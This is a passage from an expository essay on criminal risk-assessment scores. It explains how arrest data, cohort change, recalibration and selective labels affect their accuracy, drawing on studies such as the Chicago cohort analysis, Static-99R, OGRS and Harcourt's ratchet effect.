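The same bias can make a good score look bad. Suppose a score flags 200 people in each of two groups as high risk, and 120 of the 200 in each group commit new crimes. Police arrest 60 of those 120 in the first group and 30 in the second. Judged by arrests, the score would seem to be right about 30% of the people it flagged in the first group and 15% in the second, although it was right about 60% in both.

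Using past arrests as items in a score causes a further problem, because those arrests come from the same policing. Gross describes what can follow, which Harcourt calls the "ratchet effect." If police concentrate on a group with more recorded crime, they make more arrests in it, and the new arrests seem to justify the extra attention. The size of the effect in any one place depends on how differently police treat the groups, which cannot be measured from arrest records alone.

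Arrests for violence depend less on patrols than drug arrests do, because victims report many robberies and assaults, whereas the police find most drug offenses by searching for them. If two groups differ much more in drug arrests than in arrests for violence, policing is probably part of the reason. Using convictions as the outcome excludes some weak arrests, but convictions still depend on somebody noticing the crime.

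Ohlin had a similar problem with parole warrants. He told boards that a table based on warrants predicted which men would become official "trouble cases." Close supervision uncovered more offenses, and many went unrecorded where supervision was poor. In the Bronx, the measured accuracy of predictions also depended on the records. Sheldon Glueck reported that 46% of the boys flagged by the shorter tables had become delinquent, but he counted four "unofficial" offenders. Voss pointed out that the figure was 35% without them.

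In their first study, the Gluecks had tried to look beyond official records by finding the men and interviewing them. They reported finding 95% of their 500 parolees, some as far away as China, a rate that Stevenson and Cox find hard to believe. Several former parolees admitted to offenses that no official had recorded. Ohlin thought interviews measured crime better than warrants did, but were too expensive for a state to use routinely.

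## Why do scores go out of date?

A score can also stop fitting the people and place it was built for. Its predicted rates come from people released years earlier, and four things may have changed since then: the mix of people scored, the base rate, the link between the items and the outcome, and the way officials record the outcome. Recalibrating the predicted rates is enough for some of these changes, but others require new weights or new items, which amounts to building a new instrument.

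### The people scored

An aging group of offenders can make a score's predicted rearrest rates wrong even if behavior at each age stays the same. Federal probation officers in the US use a score called the Post Conviction Risk Assessment. In a test on 7,350 people, summarized by Palo Alto University, the score ranked people about equally well at all ages, with AUCs of 0.70 or higher. But within each risk category, people over 40 had fewer new arrests than younger people.

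Suppose 40% of younger people and 20% of older people in one category reoffend. If 80% of the category is young, its overall rate is 36%. If the young share later falls to 50%, the overall rate drops to 30%, and a table that still lists 36% is too high. Recalibration would correct the category's average, but the rate would still be 10 points too low for the younger people and 10 points too high for the older ones. Only changing how much age counts would fix that.

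### The base rate

Violent crime in California is a fairly pure example of a changing base rate. The Public Policy Institute of California (PPIC) studied arrests for violent felonies in the state from 1980 to 2020. Between 1990 and 2010, arrest rates gradually fell at every age but kept their familiar pattern across ages, rising through the teens, peaking in the late teens or early twenties and then falling. A score that used age would have kept ranking people correctly over those years, but its predicted rates would have become too high.

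Recalibration addresses this problem. A common method adjusts the odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 60% risk is odds of 1.5. If reoffending falls and everyone's odds halve, a 60% risk becomes 43% and a 20% risk becomes 11%. The ranking of people by risk stays the same, and the analyst has to estimate only one number, which takes far fewer recent cases than estimating new weights for every item.

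### The link between items and outcome

The shape of the California curve also changed after 2010. The violent felony arrest rate of 18-year-olds fell from 1,299 per 100,000 in 2010 to 689 in 2019, while the rate for adults as a whole rose somewhat. By 2014 the rate for 18-year-olds was below the rate for 30-year-olds, and by 2016 it was also below the rate for 35-year-olds.

These rates are for the general population, and the pattern among released prisoners may differ. If it is similar, an instrument that adds points for being 18 ranks some people in the wrong order, and no adjustment to the predicted rates can correct that.

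PPIC thinks the cause is probably generation rather than age, because people born after 1990 seem to commit less violent crime than earlier generations did at the same age. If so, giving youth less weight in 2019 would have corrected the scores only for a while, because the new weights would be wrong once the low-crime generation reached its thirties and still had lower rates. PPIC suggests that risk tools take birth year into account.

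### The recording of outcomes

For many years, the standard score in England and Wales predicted whether someone would be convicted again within two years. In *Development of a reoffending measure using the Police National Computer database*, Francis, Soothill and Humphreys (2007) pointed out that a conviction can come long after the crime, and proposed measuring reoffending from police data instead.

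In a two-year follow-up, a man who commits a burglary 20 months after release and is convicted at 26 months counts as a success if researchers use the date of conviction and a failure if they use the date of the crime. If courts become slower, fewer reconvictions will be recorded within two years, even if people commit as many crimes as before.

Official statistics also depend on who can be found in the records. The Ministry of Justice matches people leaving custody or starting a court order to the police database, but some cannot be matched and are left out. Better matching alone could therefore change the published rate.

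Recalibration is enough if a change in recording affects everyone about equally, but not if police stop making one kind of arrest. People who would mostly have been rearrested for that offense then look much safer than before, while others look the same. Researchers who still have the old records can at least apply one definition to all years before comparing them.

These changes often happen together, as they did when parole violations fell in Illinois, and outcome data alone rarely show how much each contributed.

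### The Chicago birth cohorts

A project in Chicago allowed a direct test of how fast a score can go out of date. Researchers began following children of several ages in the mid-1990s, interviewed their families at home, and later matched the children to Illinois arrest records up to 2020. *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement* (Montana, Nagin and colleagues, 2023) used data on 1,057 of them. The older group, born between 1979 and 1988, were 9, 12 or 15 when the project began. The younger group were babies, born in the mid-1990s.

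Montana and colleagues built models on the older group to predict arrest between the ages of 17 and 24, then applied them to the younger group. The simpler model was a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of items into a probability. It used six items: sex, race, self-control, family poverty, and the caregiver's marital status and immigrant generation. The other could draw on 35 items and used lasso, a form of regression that shrinks weak weights toward zero so that the model fits fewer chance patterns. Random forests gave similar results.

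| | Six items | 35 items |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, older group | 0.726 | 0.730 |
| AUC, younger group | 0.669 | 0.712 |
| Observed risk as a share of predicted risk, older group | 97% | 99% |
| The same, younger group | 53% | 64% |
| Younger White and other people | 45% | 56% |
| Younger Black people | 60% | 70% |
| Younger Latino people | 49% | 62% |
| Younger group, after adding arrests at 17 or 18 as an item | 60% | 74% |

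A share of 53% means that the predictions were about 89% too high, and 64% means about 56% too high. A young person to whom the simpler model gave a 40% risk had an actual risk of about 21%. The error appeared in every racial group, so Montana and colleagues call it cohort bias and treat it as separate from racial bias. Adding earlier arrests to the model reduced the error but did not remove it. The models also predicted too many arrests among people with very low self-control.

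The loss of ranking accuracy was smaller. Some of it may be shrinkage, the usual drop in accuracy when a model is tested on people who weren't used to build it, because the figures for the older group seem to come from the same people used to build the models. But shrinkage could not plausibly make the predictions almost twice as high as they should have been.

Montana and colleagues also built models on the younger group and compared their rankings with those from the older group's models. On average, only 53% of the people one model put in the riskiest quarter were also in the other's riskiest quarter. Different models built on the older group agreed much more, with overlaps of 65% to 98%, and Montana and colleagues concluded that social change had altered the ranking. That comparison probably overstates the effect of social change, because the models built on the older group were all fitted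 to the same people and so shared the same chance patterns. Models built on two different small groups would disagree somewhat even without social change.

Recalibration would help but would not be enough, because some of the formula's weights changed along with the overall level of risk. The intercept, which sets that overall level, fell from −0.77 to −1.70. With everything else unchanged, that would cut a person's odds of arrest by about 60%, and recalibration could correct for it. The weights for being male and for low self-control hardly changed. But the weight for having a single caregiver rose from 0.16 to 0.68, and having a first-generation immigrant caregiver went from a sign of lower risk (−0.50) to a sign of higher risk (0.45). Which weights changed depended partly on which items were in the model, so these individual figures are less reliable than the general finding that some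 weights changed.

An earlier analysis of the same data found that changes in criminal behavior and changes in policing explained the fall in arrests in roughly equal parts. Montana and colleagues got nearly identical results when they left out drug arrests, so drug policing, the most obvious explanation, doesn't seem to account for them.

The study followed a cross-section of Chicago's children, not people leaving prison, and Montana and colleagues say that someone should repeat it on people with criminal records. There is a hint that the problem would appear there too. *Social change and cohort differences in group-based arrest trajectories* (Neil, Sampson and Nagin, 2021) divided the same 1,057 people into groups by how often the police arrested them. About two-thirds of the difference between the generations arose because fewer of the younger people were in the groups with frequent arrests.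 Nearly a third arose because the generations had different arrest rates within the same group, almost entirely among the most persistent offenders, who are most like a prison population.

### The reply, and Sampson's restatement

Kleinberg, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2023) published a comment on the Chicago paper in the same journal. Two of them had already written about court algorithms in *Fragile algorithms and fallible decision-makers* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2021). They think algorithms are easy to build badly, but also that the justice system makes mistaken predictions and inconsistent judgments, with different judges treating the same type of defendant very differently. On that view, an outdated score may still be worth using, because a judge deciding without it may do worse.

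Montana and colleagues accept part of this. They say they are not questioning the value of scores, and that judges may have cohort bias too. A judge who learned the job in 1992 could easily expect too much crime from a teenager in 2015. The researchers did not measure how quickly judges adjust, which we would need to know to compare judges with scores.

How much an out-of-date rate matters also depends on the decision. A prison with room in a treatment program for 50 people can take the 50 with the highest scores even if every rate is double what it should be. With the same error, a judge who detains anyone with a risk above 30% would lock up many people whose real risk is 16%. Montana and colleagues think the second case is the important one. They compare it to a doctor deciding whether to withdraw life support, who needs to know the patient's chance of survival, not how the patient ranks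 among others. That seems right for bail and parole, where the score is supposed to help decide whether someone is dangerous enough to hold.

The sociologist Robert Sampson, one of the study's four authors, restated the argument in *Criminal Risk Assessment and the Character Trap* (2026). Using the same Chicago data, he reports that the models over-predicted arrest by more than 50%. He puts new emphasis on how predictions affect the people being assessed. Someone with an inflated prediction can be denied bail, a job or an apartment, and Sampson argues that this can push them toward the predicted behavior.

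The records that scores rely on also depend on when a person grew up. According to Sampson, drug arrests in Chicago fell by 90% between 1995 and 2020, and disorder arrests fell by almost 100%. Someone who was 18 in 1995 may therefore have a longer record than someone who behaved the same way at 18 in 2015. Even a stable trait can go with different arrest rates in different generations. In Sampson's *Marked by Time*, people born in the 1980s with high self-control had the same arrest rate at 20 as people born in the 1990s with low self-control.

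Sampson cites New York City as an example of neglect. The city's Criminal Justice Agency developed a score in 2003 to predict whether defendants would miss court, and the city used it to help decide whom to release before trial. The score was not updated until 2020. The University of Chicago Crime Lab, which Ludwig directs, worked on the update through its New York branch. Montana also cites the score as a case of slow updating, but neither Montana nor Sampson gives a figure for how wrong its predictions had become. By April 2026, in Vital City's *Does When We’re Born Make Us Who We Are?*, Sampson was describing New York as being at the forefront of updating.

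Sampson also wrote that "updating alone cannot solve the problem." Two instruments whose developers did keep updating them offer some evidence on that.

### Static-99 and its changing rates

Static-99 estimates the chance that a man convicted of a sexual offense will commit another. Karl Hanson and David Thornton developed it in the late 1990s. It has ten items, mostly about criminal history, and needs no interview, according to the Public Safety Risk Assessment Clearinghouse's *Static-99R*. *Assessing the Risk of Older Sex Offenders* (2011), a Canadian government paper, says Static-99 was not notably more accurate than its rivals and attributes its popularity to how easily different professionals can score it from widely available information. A successor, Static-2002, ranked men by risk significantly better across eight samples, but the gain for sexual reoffending was quite small, and Static-99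 stayed in use.

Evaluators relied on the original table of reoffending rates for almost a decade. Then researchers with larger datasets found that men with the same score had reoffended at significantly different rates in different samples. The scores were still useful for ranking men by risk, but evaluators could no longer report a single rate for each score.

Sexual reoffending also seems to have fallen. In 1998 Hanson and Bussière combined 61 studies covering 23,393 men and found that 13% had committed a new sexual offense after an average of four to five years. In 2018 Hanson and other colleagues reported a five-year rate of 9% for 7,225 men in 20 studies. The studies came from different places and defined reoffending differently, so the difference is only a rough guide to how much behavior changed.

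Static-99's developers repaired it in two ways. One was to change the item on age, in a 2009 revision called Static-99R. The original gave a point to men under 25 at release and none to older men, so a man of 30 and a man of 65 with the same record got the same score. Static-99R gives a point to men under 35, subtracts one from men aged 40 to 59, and subtracts three from men aged 60 or older. This changed how men ranked against each other as well as their predicted rates of reoffending, whereas recalibrating the old scores could have changed only the rates.

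The other repair was to the rates, and it took several attempts:

| Year | Change to the published rates |
|---|---|
| 2009 | New rates for Static-99R, with separate figures for different types of sample |
| 2015 | Revised rates that left out a large sample from Bridgewater |
| 2016 | New evaluators' workbook |
| 2021 | Updated five-year rates, new ten-year rates and projections for 20 years |

The separate figures were meant to account for differences in the people scored. *What Sexual Recidivism Rates Are Associated With Static-99R and Static-2002R Scores?* (Hanson et al., 2016) compared 21 studies covering 8,805 men. Men in routine samples, which include everyone convicted in a place, reoffended less on average than men whom officials had selected for treatment or as especially dangerous. *Testing the Static 99r as a risk screen* (Sandbukt et al., 2020) put the five-year reoffending rate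 across those 21 samples at 9.8%.

With separate figures, an evaluator also had to decide which group a man belonged to, and that decision could change his predicted risk while his score stayed the same. The choice matters a great deal in civil commitment, where a court can keep a man confined after his sentence because he is likely to offend again.

The rates also depended on which data the developers kept. Dropping the Bridgewater men left far fewer high-risk men, so the predicted rates for that group became less certain. *The 2015 static-99r* proposed going back to rates that included the Bridgewater men, on the grounds that those rates fit the 2009 data well and were more precise. An evaluator could therefore find two defensible sets of rates for the same men.

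*Static-99R & Static-2002R Evaluators' Workbook* (Helmus, Lee and colleagues, 2021) replaced all the earlier versions. It also added a section on men who have stayed free of new offenses since release, because the rate for a man's score on the day he left prison no longer applies if he has gone years without a new offense. Palo Alto University's *Can evaluators be confident in the relative risk differences implied by Static-99R* reports that the research behind the new rates came with a warning that anyone using the scores to judge absolute risk should consider the local base rate, if there is one. Ohlin gave states similar advice in 1951, which was to borrow the items but calculate their own rates.

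### The Offender Group Reconviction Scale

England and Wales replaced their main score several times instead of repeatedly issuing new rates for an old one. The Offender Group Reconviction Scale (OGRS) came into use in 1996. Its predecessor used age, sex, previous convictions, sentencing history and the current offense, all available to staff from central records.

The second version followed in 1999. *Predicting Reconvictions for Sexual and Violent Offences* (Taylor, 1999) described it as predicting reconviction within two years from a small number of facts, and examined how well it worked for sexual and violent crimes. A later British comparison ranked it the most accurate for every kind of reconviction, ahead of much more elaborate tools, including scales that used clinical judgments, such as the Psychopathy Checklist. A special version for sexual and violent offenses predicted violence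 no better than the general one.

The third version took another ten years. Howard, Francis and colleagues (2009) still used only age, gender and criminal history in *OGRS 3*, so staff could score people without a full assessment. The researchers also intended it as the basis for a better predictor in OASys, the longer assessment that covers things a person can change. Howard then developed a fourth version, which he described in an official collection of research from 2009 to 2013, along with new versions of the OASys predictors.

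The items staff had to look up barely changed over all these years, so most of the updating was probably in the weights and rates. This stable choice of items fits the American experience with the Salient Factor Score, whose designers kept removing items other than age and criminal record.

A full replacement lets developers deal with several kinds of change at once, including a new definition of reoffending. But, as with the Salient Factor Score, accuracy figures from different versions are hard to compare. Only a test of the old and new versions on the same recent group of people can show whether the new one is better. Staff also cannot compare a man's scores from different versions unless they score him again.

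In 2024 the Ministry of Justice published a revalidation, by Craik, Han and colleagues, of its reoffending scores, including a separate score for serious reoffending.

### Can frequent updating keep up?

Outcomes take years to arrive, so even a newly updated score is based on people released years earlier. Suppose a prison service wants to predict reoffending within two years and rebuilds its score every five. It takes everyone released in 2020, waits until the end of 2022 for the outcomes, and waits another year for slow court cases to finish. It spends 2024 building and testing the new version, which stays in use from 2025 to the end of 2029. A man released in December 2029 gets a predicted rate based on people released nine years earlier, and the prediction covers his behavior until the end of 2031. Rebuilding every year would cut the nine-year gap to about five years, but no schedule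 could eliminate it.

The Chicago data show the same problem. The youngest people in the older group turned 25 in 2013, completing that group's outcome data, and the youngest people in the younger group turned 17 the same year. Even an agency that built a model to predict arrest from age 17 to 24 as soon as the data were ready would have had only the older group to learn from, and it would have made roughly the errors that Montana and colleagues found.

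Outcomes are known sooner when the follow-up period is shorter, so a score can be built on more recent data. Montana and colleagues predicted only arrests between ages 22 and 24, using arrests from 17 to 21 as an item, but the over-prediction remained. Ohlin's method of estimating final rates from first-year violations also shortens the wait, but it works only if the timing of failures stays the same. Anyone who needs long-term predictions has to accept old data or extrapolate. The ten-year rates for Static-99R published in 2021 depend largely on men released around 2010 or earlier, and the 20-year figures are projections.

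Updating is even slower when the outcome is rare. Sandbukt and colleagues cite a five-year sexual reoffending rate of 8% in Norway. At that rate, a follow-up of 500 men would find about 40 reoffenders, spread across the 16 possible Static-99R scores. That averages fewer than three per score, so chance could greatly change the rate for a single score from one update to the next. Norway could estimate its overall rate reasonably well from 500 men, but not new weights.

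This suggests recalibrating often and rebuilding less often. The overall level of risk fell sharply in Chicago, and it takes the fewest cases to estimate. Parole researchers found in the 1970s that new weights must be estimated from thousands of cases to improve on the old ones. An agency that re-estimated the weights every year from a small sample would replace drift with chance errors.

Montana and colleagues suggest keeping the older cases but counting recent ones more heavily. If the weight of a case halves every three years, someone released nine years ago counts one-eighth as much as someone released today. This lets the score reflect new patterns without throwing away most of the data. But a short half-life leaves few cases with much influence, which makes the score unstable, while a long one makes it slow to reflect change. Montana and colleagues say the method still needs testing.

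They would also like to include measures of the social forces that affect a whole generation, so that a model could anticipate change. When they tried adding neighborhood poverty, home ownership and other census figures from when each person was 9, 13 and 17, it did not reduce the over-prediction.

Analysts also can't safely assume that a trend will continue. Many of the declines in crime and arrests that made the Chicago models predict too many arrests have since leveled off or reversed. An agency that had lowered its predicted rates because it expected arrests to keep falling would now be predicting too few.

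## How can a score be checked when its use changes the outcomes?

Using a risk score can change the outcomes it is meant to predict. A board that refuses a man parole because of his score will never learn whether he would have failed on parole. If it releases him under strict supervision, the supervision may change what he does and how much of it officials find out. Researchers who later compare predicted failure rates with recorded ones can therefore misjudge the score.

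### One table and four failure rates

A hypothetical parole board scores 400 applicants, 200 as low risk and 200 as high risk. Its table correctly gives the two groups' failure rates under ordinary supervision as 20% and 50%. The score does not include whether a man has a job and a family waiting for him. Among the high-risk men, 30 of the 100 who have both would fail, compared with 70 of the 100 who don't.

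Suppose a parole board has 400 applicants, 200 low-risk and 200 high-risk, and learns at the hearings which of them have a job and family. It releases all the low-risk men but only the 100 high-risk men with a job and family. Thirty of those 100 fail, and a researcher who sees 30% where the table predicts 50% may conclude that the table is badly out of date. If the board changed the rate to 30% and then released all 200 high-risk men, it would expect 60 failures and get 100. The score also seems less accurate at ranking people than it is. Its AUC is 0.66 for all 400 applicants but only 0.56 for the 300 released, because the board did not release the high-risk men who were most likely to fail.

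Outcomes exist only for people the decision-maker chose to release, which statisticians call the problem of selective labels. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that a model built on such data estimates how likely people are to fail if an official has already judged them safe enough to release. Bail scores have the same problem, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), because earlier judges' decisions hide some of the outcomes the scores are supposed to predict.

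*Ground(less) Truth* (2023) separates the problem of selective labels from the problem that a decision can change the outcome itself. If the invented board required its 100 high-risk parolees to see an officer every week, and this prevented 10 of their 30 failures, their failure rate would fall to 20%, the same as for the low-risk men. The score would look useless, although the board had used it to direct extra supervision to the men who needed it.

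Closer supervision also uncovers more parole violations. If officers catch 30 of the other 80 men in violations that ordinary supervision would have missed, 50 of the 100 go back to prison.

| What happens to the high-risk men | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| The board releases all 200 under ordinary supervision | 100 | 50% |
| The board releases only the 100 with a job and family | 30 | 30% |
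| Weekly supervision also prevents 10 failures | 20 | 20% |
| Officers also catch 30 men breaking rules | 50 | 50% |

The last rate matches the table exactly, but only because the extra rule-breaking happens to cancel out the effects of selection and supervision. A researcher who saw this match would probably call the table accurate.

The third difficulty is that people respond to the score. Prisoners can change some items without becoming safer. If the score gives a point for naming a parole adviser, 40 typical high-risk men might each find one and move into the low-risk group. About 20 of them would still fail, raising the low-risk group's failure rate from 20% (40 of 200 men) to 25% (60 of 240). Officials respond too. An officer who knows that a man is high risk may send him back for a missed appointment that the officer would forgive in somebody else. In 1936, Burgess hoped that officers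 would instead use the predicted rates to prevent failures.

### What a parole board did with a table

Researchers tested how a prediction table affected the US Board of Parole's decisions from November 1971 to June 1972, before the Board adopted the Salient Factor Score. They first offered a seven-item score from California. According to the National Council on Crime and Delinquency, which ran the project, Board members distrusted a score with so few items and objected that it ignored a man's conduct in prison and his plans for release. The researchers then built a table of 20 equally weighted items. They picked promising items from the records of 255 parolees, then dropped any that predicted in the wrong direction in the records of another 60. The new items included a clean disciplinary record in prison and having a parole adviser.

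The last digit of a man's prison number determined which of four groups his case fell into. In the first, Board members saw the table's prediction and filled in a form with their own estimate of his chance of success. In the second, they filled in the form without seeing the prediction. In the third, they saw the prediction but had no form, and in the fourth, they worked as usual. The table below shows the average number of further months in prison the Board ordered in each group, counting immediate parole as zero.

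| | Table and form | Form only | Table only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 575 | 477 | 173 | 956 |
| Months, all cases | 9.2 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 7.3 |
| Months, worst risks (1–7 points) | 11.4 | 12.3 | 12.9 | 8.8 |
| Months, middle risks (8–16 points) | 9.6 | 8.2 | 8.3 | 7.5 |
| Months, best risks (17–20 points) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Decisions with a split vote | 21% | 17% | 16% | 16% |

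The table changed how members judged risk. Their estimates correlated 0.74 with its predictions when they saw it and 0.53 when they did not. Two members judging the same man differed by about 13 points on average with the table and 16 without it. But they disagreed about what to do with him just as often either way. This is not very surprising, because members who agree that a man has a 60% chance of success can still disagree about whether that is good enough.

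The researchers had expected the table to shorten prison terms because it gave higher chances of success than members did. The average was about 70% in the table and about 61% in members' estimates, whether or not they had seen the table. Instead, the men in the three test groups got terms about a month and a half longer on average. Only the best risks did slightly better, and only when members saw the table. Members were also more likely to lower an estimate when the table was less favorable than to raise one when it was more favorable.

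The form alone lengthened terms almost as much as the table did, so making members think about risk probably caused much of the effect. The researchers warned that the effect might also wear off once the Board got used to the table.

They took the gap between 61% and 70% as a sign that members were too pessimistic. That may be partly right, but the table's rates came from men earlier boards had paroled, while members were judging all applicants, including men they would refuse. If the earlier boards had picked the better risks at each score, as the invented board did, the average applicant was a worse risk than the table implied.

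In their summary of the project, *The Utilization of Experience in Parole Decision-Making* (1974), Gottfredson, Wilkins and colleagues reported that few parole boards had used prediction tables in individual cases. Board members saw even a valid table as only marginally useful.

### Do officials improve on the score when they override it?

The best-designed evidence on overrides comes from bail decisions in Wisconsin. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) score rates the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a new crime, and a formula turns the ratings into a recommendation for cash bail or release on a signature. Researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge saw the recommendation. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports that the judge went against it in slightly more than 30% of those cases.

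Random assignment makes it possible to test whether seeing the score helps, even though nobody knows what detained people would have done. In an invented example, a judge sees the score for 1,000 defendants but not for another 1,000, and releases 700 from each group. Of those released, 120 commit crimes in the first group and 140 in the second. Because defendants were assigned at random, about the same number in each group would have committed crimes if released. With the score, the judge must therefore have detained about 20 more people who would have committed crimes and about 20 fewer who would not. The calculation works only if the score affects defendants solely through the judge's decision.

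In Wisconsin, seeing the formula's recommendation did not significantly improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions. Always following the formula would generally have been less accurate than letting the judge decide. This suggests that the judge's overrides did more good than harm, but we can't conclude from one court that judges in general improve on scores.

Thomas Cohen and colleagues reported in 2016 that federal probation officers overrode about one in ten ratings from the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, nearly always to raise them. The people whose ratings were raised went on to reoffend at about the rates that their original ratings predicted, so the overrides seem to have done little to improve the predictions. But a higher rating usually brings closer supervision, which may have prevented some of the failures that officers expected and uncovered others that would have gone undetected.

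Overrides that keep a man in prison despite a low predicted risk are even harder to judge, because nobody can observe whether he would have committed a crime if released. By contrast, a board can see its mistake when it releases a man despite a high predicted risk and he commits a crime. If a board learns only from the mistakes it can see, it will therefore tend to become too cautious.

### Harcourt's ratchet

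If using a score changes what officials record, those records can distort the next version of the score. Harcourt's *From the Ne'er-Do-Well to the Criminal History Category* (2003) works through an example of this ratchet effect in police stops.

Harcourt imagines a city with two million men aged 15 to 40, a quarter of them from a minority group. The offending rate is 4.95% in the minority and 2.02% in the majority, so the minority accounts for 45% of offenders. The police stop 150,000 men a year and jail every offender they stop. In the first year, they aim 45% of the stops at the minority. After that, they set the minority's share of stops equal to its share of the previous year's arrests. Harcourt also assumes that each extra offender in jail means one fewer on the street.

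| Year | Minority share of stops | Minority share of arrests | Minority offending rate at year's end | Majority offending rate at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 67% | 4.7% | 2.1% |
| 2 | 67% | 82% | 4.1% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 82% | 90% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| 4 | 90% | 93% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| 5 | 93% | 94% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

By the end of the fifth year, the two groups offend at about the same rate, but 94% of the men arrested that year belong to the minority. The problem starts in the first year, when minority men make up 45% of those stopped. A stop is about two and a half times as likely to find an offender among them, so they make up 67% of arrests. The police then treat 67% as the minority's share of offenders, when their actual share is still about 45%.

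Barnes (2008), in *Against Judgment*, a review of Harcourt's later book, replies that the ratchet depends on police relying slavishly on biased data. Harcourt's own numbers support this. In the first year the police stopped 67,500 minority men and arrested 3,341 (4.95%), and stopped 82,500 majority men and arrested 1,664 (2.02%). Dividing arrests by stops would recover the true rates and stop the ratchet. Margalioth (2008), in *Looking at Prediction from an Economics Perspective*, also sees no theoretical flaw in statistical prediction when officials use it properly. But correcting the data this way requires the police to keep good records of the people they stop and let go, and to use them.

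Another objection is that Harcourt assumes people hardly change their behavior in response to policing. If the extra stops deterred minority men from offending, police would find less crime through them, and sensible police would shift their attention elsewhere. In Gross's summary, Harcourt answers that the groups may respond differently. People with few legal ways of earning money may keep offending despite the stops, while people in the other group notice that they are unlikely to be caught and offend more. Total crime could then rise even though a larger share of stops found crime. Barnes accepts that this is possible but notes that little is known about how strongly each group responds.

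A parole table avoids the simple form of the mistake because it already divides failures by releases, but supervision can still distort it. The invented board recorded failures for 50 of its 100 high-risk parolees, but 30 of those 50 had returned to prison for rule-breaking that officers found only because they were watching closely. If the next table gives similar men a 50% risk, the board will supervise them just as closely and get the same result. Counting only new crimes would reduce this problem but not remove it.

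### Does contact with the justice system raise the score?

Arrests may also change the person. *Criminogenic or Criminalized?* (Prins, 2019) used data on 503 boys from Pittsburgh public schools whom researchers had followed from age 7 to 28. In each round of interviews, the boys reported their attitudes to acts such as stealing, fighting and selling drugs, how often they did these things, and how many of their friends did. After an arrest or conviction, boys reported more favorable attitudes to such acts, did them more often, and had more friends who did them. Many risk scores count similar facts.

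Boys who get arrested differ from other boys to begin with, and Prins dealt with this in two ways. He weighted the data so that boys with and without arrests were similar in school performance, mental health, neighborhood and other measured factors. He also compared each boy with himself over time, which removes the influence of any stable trait, even an unmeasured one. Neither method can fully rule out the influence of a change just before the arrest, such as joining a gang.

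Prins concludes that the risk factors for staying in the justice system differ from those for entering it, and warns against extending scores developed on convicted people to policing, bail and sentencing. The warning seems fair, but the finding does not show that the scores predict badly for people who already have a record. Having delinquent friends may reliably predict that a man will reoffend, even if he met them because of an arrest. The finding matters more for interpreting a score, because a high score may partly reflect what the justice system has already done to someone, and another spell in prison might raise it further.

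*Under the Radar or Under Arrest* (Beardslee, Miltimore and colleagues, 2019) compared 532 California boys who had just been arrested for the first time with 99 boys who had done similar things but had no arrests. Six months later, the boys whose cases officials had handled most leniently reported less offending than before, while those whom a court had formally found delinquent reported more violence. The boys without arrests had not changed. So contact with the justice system does not always make behavior worse, and how officials handle a case may matter a great deal.

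But the same study makes the measurement problem look worse. Every group of previously arrested boys was more likely to be arrested during the study than the boys with no earlier arrests, even after the researchers adjusted for how much offending the boys reported. An earlier arrest therefore predicted a later one partly because the boy was already known to the justice system. A score that counts past arrests and is tested on new arrests looks more accurate because of this. The comparison group was small, though, and consisted of volunteers found through flyers and other boys in the study.

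### Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers

Researchers can recover some of the missing outcomes by comparing officials who release different shares of similar people. Suppose the invented board has two panels and assigns cases to them at random, so that each sees 200 high-risk men like the ones described above. The strict panel releases 100, and 30 fail. The lenient panel releases 150, and 65 fail. The 50 extra men account for 35 extra failures, a 70% failure rate that can't be calculated from the strict panel's records alone.

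The calculation assumes that the lenient panel releases everyone the strict panel would, plus some others. If the panels look for different things in a man, the extra 50 are not a clearly defined group, and the 70% means little.

Economists have used differences between judges in this way to study the effects of prison, and *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) extends the idea to building prediction models. The best-known use of these differences to test a score concerns bail in New York City. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues estimated in 2018 that if judges had followed a machine-learning score, crime by released defendants could have fallen by up to 25% with no more people in jail, or the number of people jailed could have fallen by up to 42% with no more crime. Both estimates assume that judges would have followed the score.

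The method does not make prisoners worse off, because the panels already differ. But it depends on an existing unfairness, since 50 men in the example are free only because they drew the lenient panel by lot. A board that noticed this should probably try to make its panels more consistent, and researchers would then lose their comparison.

The method also can't show how the men whom every panel refuses would have done on parole. One proposal is to count a person as a failure if officials consistently refuse to release people like him. In the example, both panels refuse the same 50 men. Counting them all as failures would put the high-risk failure rate at 58% instead of the true 50%, because 15 of them would have succeeded. Any prejudice that all the panels shared would also go into the table as fact.

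### Setting limits on what nobody can observe

Researchers can also work out the lowest and highest failure rates that the data allow. The strict panel released 100 high-risk men and saw 30 failures. Anywhere from none to all of the 100 men it held might have failed if released, so the rate for the whole group is between 15% and 65%. If the researchers assume that the men held are at least as risky as those released, the lower limit rises to 30%. The lenient panel's results give a range of 33% to 58% without that assumption, so lowering the table's rate from 50% to 30% would be a mistake.

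Limits like these require no experiment, and they show how much is unknown, but they are often too wide to settle a decision. If a board acted on the upper limit, it would hold many men who would have succeeded, and if it acted on the lower limit, it would release many who would fail.

### Releasing some people by lot

The most direct remedy is to release some people at random. If the invented board released 20 men chosen at random from the 100 high-risk men it would normally refuse, about 14 would fail. The researcher would estimate the group's risk at 70%, although with so few men the estimate could easily be off by 20 points. The board could have avoided those failures, and some would be crimes against people who never agreed to take part in the experiment. The opposite experiment, holding randomly chosen men who would otherwise go free, is much harder to defend because it would take away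 their liberty just to collect data.

Deciding parole by lot is easiest to justify near the cut-off, where the board is unsure and could reasonably decide either way. A lottery used only there would show whether the cut-off is in the right place, but it wouldn't show whether the highest scores are accurate.

Harcourt would go much further, making police searches random and ending predictions of dangerousness in punishment after conviction. Barnes objects that somebody would still have to decide what to randomize, that much police work would be wasted, and that the US Supreme Court has been hostile to arbitrary punishment. Barnes prefers to mix profiling with random selection. On some days highway police would use a profile to choose which drivers to stop, and on other days they would choose at random among speeding drivers, who are nearly all of the drivers on the road. The random days would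 give unbiased data for the next profile. Barnes doubts that this would carry over easily to other parts of the justice system, and parole has no obvious equivalent to a road where almost everyone is breaking the law.

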